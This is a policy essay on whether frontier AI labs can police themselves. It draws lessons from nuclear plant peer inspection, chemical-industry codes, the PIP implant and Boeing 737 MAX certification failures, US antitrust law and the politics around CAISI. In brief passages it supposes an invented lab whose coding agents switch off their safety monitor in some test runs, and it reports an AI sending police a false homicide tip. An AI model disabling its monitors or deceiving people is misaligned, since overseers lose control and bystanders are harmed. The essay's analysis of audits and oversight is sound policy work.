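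But certification may not have had a fair test, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original requirements, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do most of the same things, which left less for certification to add. The draft also mentions two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. Outside auditors can probably help, but hiring them won't make a programme effective if its members have to do little and face no penalties.

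### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had made sure operators elsewhere learned from it. By the end of 1979 the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

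The best-known account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the regulation scholar Joseph Rees. The title comes from the industry's belief that an accident at one plant could force all the others to close. Even a company with excellent reactors therefore had a reason to care how the worst operator in the country ran its plant.

INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. Some of the inspectors work for INPO and others come from different power companies, so a shift supervisor may be observed by someone who does the same job elsewhere. The team reads procedures but spends much of its time watching people operate and repair the plant. It then reports its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

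INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and tells other operators what to learn from them. This kind of sharing was missing before Three Mile Island. If a valve sticks open at a plant in Ohio, operators elsewhere can hear about it and check their own valves that week.

INPO's grades are confidential, which makes staff readier to admit mistakes, but chief executives see each other's grades. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the heads of all the companies the results for each plant, which was probably embarrassing for anyone with a 4. The chemical association also tried to use embarrassment, but its members had graded themselves.

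A bad grade can also cost a company money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a company that left because it disliked its grade would have trouble getting the damage insurance that federal rules require for operating its reactors.

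### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

INPO's methods came closest to failing at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, and its leaders pressed executives at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve it. The company put up with the grades, the embarrassment and the private warnings for years, and little changed.

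In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that control room operators at a Philadelphia Electric plant had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the company to shut the plant and later fined it $1.25 million. The company drew up a recovery plan, but INPO thought the plan blamed the operators for a problem that began with senior management. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company so in a scathing letter in January 1988. Within months Philadelphia Electric's chairman and president had left. The plant didn't restart until 1989.

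INPO deserves some credit for recognising that the problem lay with the company's executives, and for saying so in terms that a government agency might have avoided. But its criticism had this effect only after the NRC had closed the plant. Before the closure, the company could ignore INPO, but afterwards the reactor earned nothing and the company had to buy replacement electricity every day.

King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve the NRC. The NRC also has its own inspectors at every plant and can read INPO's reports, so it can check for itself how strict INPO is. This resembles the bottom row of the table, in which government does little because the body does a lot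 and government can check.

The NRC has lent INPO some of its authority in other ways. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to improve the training of plant workers, and the NRC let INPO accredit the training programmes instead of writing detailed rules of its own. The public benefits much less from the arrangement. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them, so people who live near a reactor have to trust that the NRC reads the reports and acts on them.

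Reactors became more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is harder to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC became much stricter after Three Mile Island and operators would have learned something from the accident anyway. Every company joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this problem as one reason to study the chemical industry instead.

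INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Years of visits by INPO and the NRC had not prevented this. The case for INPO is therefore good but not overwhelming, and it rests more on detailed history than on statistics like those available for Responsible Care.

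### Which conditions the frontier labs share

King and Lenox explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not by three differences: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition between them, and oversight by the NRC. The history suggests that a few other differences also mattered.

| Condition | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,500, of which 130–160 were members | About 55, all members | About five |
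| Competition | Strong | Weak, because most had a regional monopoly | Very strong |
| Public authority behind the body | Enforced pollution law, not the programme's codes | Could shut a reactor | No American regulator can stop a release |
| What inspectors judged | At first nothing, later management systems | How people ran the plant | No agreed standard yet |
| Cost of a bad result | Almost none | Embarrassment, higher premiums, attention from the NRC | Not yet settled |
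| Harm from another company's accident | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation, forced shutdowns, shared bills | Uncertain |

The labs' main advantage in disciplining themselves is that there are only five of them. Their chief executives can all meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped cooperating. Mancur Olson, an economist who studied collective action, argued that small groups find it easier to provide something that benefits all their members. Inspecting five labs would certainly be easier for SAFA than inspecting 160 firms would have been for the chemical association.

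Competition is a much bigger obstacle. In the 1980s a power company in Pennsylvania couldn't take customers from one in Georgia, so it lost no business by lending the Georgia company its best engineers. State regulators also let power companies recover most of their reasonable costs from customers, usually including safety costs. A frontier lab that sends an engineer to inspect a rival may learn something worth billions, and the rival knows it. Labs could use former employees or outside firms instead, but peer inspection works partly because the inspectors currently do the same job as the people they inspect.

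INPO's inspectors also knew what to look for. Many of its early leaders came from the US Navy, which had run reactors safely for more than 20 years and had firm views about how to do it. No group has comparable experience of running frontier AI safely. If the invented lab's agents switch off their monitor in six of 200 runs, a SAFA inspector can report this, but nobody can yet say with much authority how many such runs would earn a lab a 1 or a 4.

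The lack of a regulator matters most, because it was a regulator that finally changed Peach Bottom. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by one of Lenox's co-authors, says that effective programmes judge compliance clearly and impartially, and use the threat of government regulation or the power of outside organisations to discipline their members. King and Lenox think that "informed outsiders" should impose the penalties, so that the people doing it know when a penalty is needed and don't use it to hurt a competitor.

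King and Lenox suggest that the outsiders could be independent certifiers, the press or campaign groups instead of officials. A few large customers could probably put more pressure on a lab than a small fine would. But they would need to see the findings, and INPO gets frank answers mainly by keeping its findings from the public. INPO can combine secrecy with penalties because the NRC can see the findings, whereas a private AI body without a regulator would have to choose between the two.

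### Whether one accident would hurt every lab

A supporter of SAFA could reply that AI labs should be able to discipline each other as nuclear operators do, because in both industries a disaster at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them.

The reply is partly right, as a second toy example shows. Suppose a precaution costs a lab 10 and cuts the industry's expected losses by 30, spread equally over five labs, so that each lab saves 6. If all five labs took the precaution, each would pay 10 and save 30. But a lab that skips it saves 10 and loses only 6, so it is 4 better off whatever the others do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that companies are tempted to free-ride when the whole industry bears the cost of a failure.

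Shared exposure has made the temptation smaller, though. The lab now gains 4 by cheating instead of 10, so if the body catches one cheat in five, it needs a penalty of 20, not 50. The body still needs a penalty because the lab still gains by cheating.

Chemical companies could also be harmed by each other's accidents. The Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, and its leaders knew it. They created Responsible Care in response, but its members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. King and Lenox suggest that this is because the members were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without changing how companies behave. Frontier labs could also protect their reputation through advertising, which costs less than delaying a model.

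Nuclear operators shared regulatory and financial risks as well as a reputation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other reactors of the same make shut down until their owners had modified them. Since 1975, federal law has also made every operator help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. An operator must pay regardless of its public image, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor.

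The Hugging Face break-in offers limited and mixed evidence of how far AI labs share the consequences of each other's accidents. California sued only OpenAI, but the White House asked six companies to sign the accord that followed. A worse accident would probably spread the blame more widely. It might also lead OpenAI's customers to switch to Anthropic, whereas electricity customers could not switch suppliers.

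The labs could tie their interests together more closely by copying the nuclear rule in a contract, so that if one lab had a serious accident, each of the others would pay, say, $100 million towards compensating the victims. Every lab would then have a financial interest in its rivals' monitors working, and would want SAFA to employ demanding inspectors. Competition law restricts how far rivals can punish each other, but an agreement to compensate victims should be easier to defend than one to keep a competitor off the market.

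They could also agree in advance that SAFA will report any serious fault to a public authority if the lab hasn't repaired it within, say, 60 days. INPO made such decisions case by case, and at Peach Bottom it relied on private pressure for years. A fixed deadline would spare SAFA's staff from deciding whether to report one of their funders. It would be difficult, though, to find an authority that could act on the report. CAISI could read it but couldn't order a repair. The European Commission can order a recall, but probably only of a model that the lab has put on the European market, and the invented lab uses its coding agents only internally.

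## Companies outside the body, smaller rivals and competition law

SAFA could discipline only the companies that join it. Meta, xAI, most developers of downloadable models and the Chinese labs probably won't join at first. The founders would struggle to make them join, because American competition law limits what rivals may agree to do to other companies. A national law could bind far more of them, but critics say it would also protect the biggest labs from smaller competitors, a charge that applies to SAFA too.

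### What an outsider gains

A company outside the body can catch up while the members wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI's leading figures were coming to think a slowdown might be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes even a six-week delay substantial.

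Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. InfoCom reports that without such a law, Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. If the lab that argues hardest for waiting will do only this much on its own, a voluntary body is unlikely to get much more from its members.

A rough calculation shows why. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a 90-day wait delayed every new model from SAFA members by the full 90 days, and Meta didn't wait, Meta would be about one month behind after one generation and two months ahead after the next. Real progress is less predictable, partly because followers learn from leaders, but a lab's board would probably make a similar calculation.

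### What SAFA or a law could do about each outsider

xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, may be the easiest to recruit. Musk posted "Dario is right" when Amodei called for outside evaluators and a slower pace. Meta is harder, because Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination in principle. SAFA could test the products both companies sell, but it couldn't see their internal models without permission. Both have signed the White House accord, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that all six signatories are working on different versions of self-regulation. These companies may therefore have auditors without having the same standards.

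A federal law could bind both companies without their agreement. The White House has already claimed some authority over companies that join no auditing body. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". But that statement is not a law, and a company that ignored it might have a good defence in court.

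SAFA could download a finished open model and test it without anyone's consent, so in one way open models are easier to check than closed ones. But a bad result would come too late, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and a user with modest skills can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A law could require tests before release and forbid American websites and cloud companies to host a model that failed. It couldn't erase existing copies either, so most of its value would come from the tests.

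SAFA would have even less influence over Chinese labs, since it could test the models they publish but offer them little reason to join. American law could require foreign models to pass tests before anyone sells them in the United States, as Hassabis proposes, but it couldn't give auditors access to a laboratory in Beijing or control what that laboratory used internally.

Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese labs down. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres outside the country, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to add three export bills he supports to defence legislation that must pass this year. These measures might give American labs more time to be careful, but they wouldn't make Chinese models safer. Auditing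 Chinese labs would take an agreement between the two governments, which Sacks considers very unlikely. Neither government signed November's Paris call.

### Why rivals may share a standard but not a delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They usually judge a shared product standard more leniently, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, because a good standard makes products safer and easier to compare. Companies risk breaking the law when they use the standard against a rival or agree to supply less. A rival harmed by such conduct can sue for three times its losses.

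Three Supreme Court cases show where standards bodies go wrong.

The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer who wasn't a member, without giving him notice, an explanation or a hearing. A federal statute gave the Exchange the job of regulating its members, but in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) the Supreme Court held that it had broken competition law, because nothing in the statute justified treating the dealer so unfairly.

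SAFA has no statute behind it. Google rents computing power to other AI companies and is generally free to choose its customers. But if SAFA's members agreed that Google should refuse a lab that wouldn't join, the lab could call this a boycott and sue all of them.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. An executive of the leading manufacturer, who sat on the society's boiler committee, helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter to discourage the competitor's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though its leadership hadn't approved the letter and the society had gained nothing from it.

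This precedent is awkward for an organisation that would depend on engineers from its founding labs. If a small company asked SAFA whether its agent monitor met the standard, an engineer on loan from OpenAI might write the answer. If that answer was misleading and OpenAI's sales staff passed it to customers, SAFA could have to pay for the damage.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the National Electrical Code to approve its plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. The largest maker of steel conduit and its allies paid for 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The steel company argued that, because many states adopted the code as law, its campaign was lobbying and therefore exempt from competition law. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body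 whose members had a financial interest in the result.

SAFA's founders might not need to pack a meeting with supporters, since they could hold most of the votes from the start. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. Google's investment in Anthropic adds to this concern because it links the financial interests of two of the three founders.

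A sincere concern for safety isn't a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. An agreement between labs to delay their models could meet the same objection. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

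### How much protection the law offers

Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standards work before condemning it. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the work in time, anyone who sues it over that work can recover only actual losses, not three times as much.

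SAFA might not qualify. The Act covers organisations that are open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A body controlled by three labs would struggle to meet the first two conditions. The Act also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it, so it wouldn't have helped the leading manufacturer in *Hydrolevel*. A related law covers joint research, but Holland & Knight describe the existing protections as only partial.

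Full immunity usually requires a statute or close public supervision. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC direct power over them. In 2015 it denied immunity to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, because the state hadn't actively supervised the board when it drove cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. Informal encouragement gives even less protection. In 1940 the Court held that officials' tacit approval didn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by oil companies. The White House reportedly told SAFA's founders to agree on standards among themselves, but that instruction wouldn't protect them in court.

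The table sorts SAFA's reported functions by legal risk and adds two stronger measures that nobody has reported SAFA is planning. It relies mainly on the distinctions in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Function | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting incidents | Low | Mostly technical information about faults and attacks |
| Support for outside tests before release | Low, if each lab sets its own release date | Members mustn't learn each other's plans from the results |
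| Defining how labs keep past promises | Low for a monitor test, high for a promise to pause | A shared pause limits what customers can buy |
| Certifying auditors | Higher | A refusal could cost an audit firm most of its frontier work |
| Deciding which models need assessment | Higher | The founders would be setting a threshold for their rivals |
| An agreed delay before release (not reported) | High | Competitors would be restricting output together |
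| Refusing to deal with non-members (not reported) | High | A boycott |

SAFA could reduce the middle risks by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for a refusal and letting someone outside the founding labs hear appeals. It could do much less about the last two risks. The measures that would put the most pressure on outsiders are therefore also the riskiest for SAFA to use. Sharing reports of faults is its safest function, but it would do little to change an outsider's behaviour.

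### What officials said in 2026

Officials have so far been open to companies sharing safety information but suspicious of anything broader. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy under which sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break the law. Two of the Biden administration's competition enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also argued that existing law was sufficient.

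The labs disagree about how much relief from competition law they need. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one to work together on safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane is probably right that incident reports and common tests don't need a waiver, but an agreed slowdown would need much more than a meeting with the Justice Department.

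A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a narrow exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. This would help SAFA run a reporting system, but it wouldn't give companies the right to delay models together or exclude a competitor.

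The labs have little official guidance on working together. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by July, according to aicentral. The International Center for Law and Economics made a submission proposing a safe zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market, a limit SAFA's founders would almost certainly exceed.

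The founders could ask the Justice Department to review their plan before they launch and say whether it would sue. This would be worth doing, although the answer wouldn't stop a private company or a state from suing. A law that ordered every lab to wait 60 days would avoid the legal risk, because the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything. Each lab can also lawfully slow down by itself, as Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to do in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he tells them to stop pretending they need to "form a cartel". He is right about the law, but if one lab followed his advice, its rivals could still carry on.

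### Whether audits protect the biggest labs

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's proposals would hurt small companies. He objects that they impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026, reprinted in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

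The figures support him if the rules cover everyone. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, which would be 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million and 0.002% for one with sales of $50 billion. Charging for every model would be worse still, because a firm that customised 200 models for its clients would pay $60 million even if each needed only the cheapest audit in the paper, at $300,000.

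But a law can exempt small companies. Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amodei answered the same charge in August by saying that the rules he supports cover only cutting-edge models and exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training expenditure. The Illinois law starts at $500 million of revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its revenue, which seems very unlikely to stop it from growing.

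The details of the threshold matter, however. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Sacks thinks this would eventually catch much smaller companies. His concern would be reasonable if computing power were the only test. Suppose a training run of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In six years the same run would cost $2.5 million, which many start-ups could afford.

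A bill also has to specify whether the computing power used to build an original model counts towards the total for a customised version. If it does, a small firm could cross the threshold by slightly adapting another company's large model. Adding a revenue condition would prevent this, but it would also exempt a well-funded new lab that had a dangerous model and no sales. Anthropic's June proposal covers that case by also counting research spending above $1 billion.

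Thresholds also leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. The best compromise is probably to require full audits only for large companies, and a few cheap or publicly funded tests for any model that shows a specific dangerous ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Start-ups could then afford to comply, but their size wouldn't exempt them from these tests.

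Townhall's opinion piece on regulatory capture argues that liability is fairer than audits because it grows with the harm a product does. It criticises Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability, but his November proposals have since addressed this by keeping companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. The piece also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. This is a fair warning about regulators who decide which companies may compete, but the Board controlled routes and fares, while a separate agency certified aircraft as safe. Many new airlines entered the market after Congress ended the Board's control and kept the safety rules. Kahn (2026) observes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

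Waiting for approval could hurt small companies more than audit fees do. A start-up with one product and six months of cash could fail while it waited for a test, while a large lab could keep selling its older models. In August Sacks compared Hassabis's proposed body to the DMV, the American driver-licensing office known for its queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, quotes him as calling the "self" in the body's self-regulation "a total fig leaf" for a new government agency. The risk of delay is a good argument against making every model wait for approval, but not against an annual audit, which doesn't hold up a release.

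SAFA wouldn't report to government, so Sacks's complaint about a disguised agency wouldn't apply to it. The charge that it protects incumbents applies more strongly, because its founders would help decide which models count as frontier, what the tests measure and who may audit. 李 reports worries that SAFA could create a new barrier to entry and make it hard for open-model developers to help write the standards. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, but it signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so he doesn't object to every shared commitment.

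A small company could legally ignore SAFA, but not a statute. That freedom might not last if hospitals, insurers or Illinois courts came to expect a SAFA-approved auditor. The company would then face a requirement that its competitors had written, with no vote on it and no legislator to complain to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a federal agency that would enforce safety testing and also encourage competition. SAFA could do a little to encourage competition itself by giving smaller developers and customers real votes and by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

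Changing the fees or voting rules would not solve the shortage of auditors. If the largest labs hired the few qualified teams on long contracts, a smaller rival might be unable to get an audit at any price. Whoever certifies auditors could require them to reserve some time for smaller clients, and a law could postpone a company's deadline if no qualified auditor was available.

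## What can go wrong when the state stands behind the auditor

A law can bind companies that would ignore SAFA, but it also puts a government's authority behind the audit, even when the audit is poor. In Europe, a state-approved certifier passed fraudulent breast implants for years. In the United States, the federal government approved an airliner model that crashed twice in five months. AI audits could fail in the same ways. CAISI, the American office most likely to supervise them, has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its test reports.

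### False assurance and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its safety documents. The implants still carried the CE mark, which medical devices need in the European Union. PIP got the mark through TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier that it chose and paid. TÜV Rheinland's approval counted throughout the EU because the German authorities had designated it for this work.

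The rules required TÜV Rheinland to examine the design documents, approve PIP's quality system and visit periodically to check that PIP was following it. They allowed surprise visits and product tests but didn't require either. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected the implants or PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors.

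French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Experts advising the British government estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term risk to health.

When a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP did deceive TÜV Rheinland, as the certifier says, but inspections are of little use if they work only on honest companies.

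The official mark probably made the harm worse. A surgeon had little reason to ask what was in an implant when a government-approved body had already checked it. A hospital might stop questioning a lab that had a SAFA certificate, and it would probably trust a government-licensed auditor even more. An auditor who worked as TÜV Rheinland did would also be easy to fool. With ten days' notice, the invented lab whose coding agents switch off their monitor could shut down the worst agents until the auditor left.

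A 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Researchers who checked 391 employers after the law took effect found published audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken the law.

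Defenders of state backing can argue that a purely private certifier could have missed the PIP fraud just as easily, and that governments could fix the system afterwards. The EU now requires surprise visits at least once every five years, and national authorities and the European Commission jointly examine the certifiers. But the stricter rules left fewer certifiers and long queues, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Frontier AI has only a handful of qualified assessors, so losing even two could cause similar delays.

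### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Even in aviation, where the state is heavily involved, American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoint a manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. They stay on the company's payroll. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

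Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft was extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment of MCAS.

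Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. It didn't test how they would cope if the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off several other alarms. During development Boeing gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail as originally planned, but didn't update the assessment it had sent to the FAA. MCAS also took readings from one sensor at a time, so a single fault could activate it repeatedly. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

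In a 2016 company survey, 39% of Boeing's appointed employees who responded said they felt undue pressure, according to a House committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

Delegation doesn't fully explain the FAA's failure. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA had full legal power to ground the aircraft, but it wrongly chose to warn pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

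An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reasons the FAA was. It would have few staff, the lab's engineers would know the model better, and every week of checking would delay a release. It might let the lab run the 200 tests of its coding agents and only review the results. The lab could then expand the agents' permissions the following month without repeating the tests, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

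Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve Boeing's appointed employees individually and bars manufacturers from interfering with their work. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself until it has checked the company's main assumptions. It had already taken back the final sign-off of each new MAX, and began returning some of it only in September 2025. These changes show that a regulator can take back work it has delegated. SAFA could do the same only if its members agreed, and they would be the companies giving up the work.

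### Political control of the testers

A government that sponsors an auditor can also interfere with it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director.

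CAISI also became less open. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department deleted details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. By October the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes the president's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

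CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that it has, and others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

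Political control matters more when the government can block a model. This year the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. If Congress gave the government a general power to block releases without requiring it to rely on published test results, every major release could lead to a similar struggle.

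The British institute, AISI, is larger and has had more influence over its own government, but it is also vulnerable to American politics. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

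Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI didn't receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill and that it got its access back after 17 days.

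A private auditor wouldn't necessarily be safer. The White House could make the same request about METR or SAFA, and a lab that wanted government contracts would probably comply. But a private auditor with its own money can at least choose its director and keep publishing, which CAISI apparently couldn't.

Congress could make CAISI harder to sideline by writing its existence and duties into law. A bipartisan House bill would do this, and the science committee approved it unanimously in June. According to Transformer, the bill would give CAISI some protection from a hostile administration. A stronger version would also require CAISI to publish its findings by a fixed deadline, with only dangerous details removed. The White House could still appoint a weak director, but it couldn't lawfully order staff to withhold the reports.

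### Whether CAISI could test frontier models at scale

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual money | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million this year from a government loan | About £66 million, or roughly $88 million |
| Staff | Perhaps 30 | Roughly 100 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Reports on models | Publication stopped in June | Publishes its research |
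| Main political problem in 2026 | Two directors gone, senior staff drawn towards the White House | The United States asked labs to withhold new models |

The figure for AISI's annual budget comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in total government backing. CAISI's staff figure is a rough inference from Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many people.

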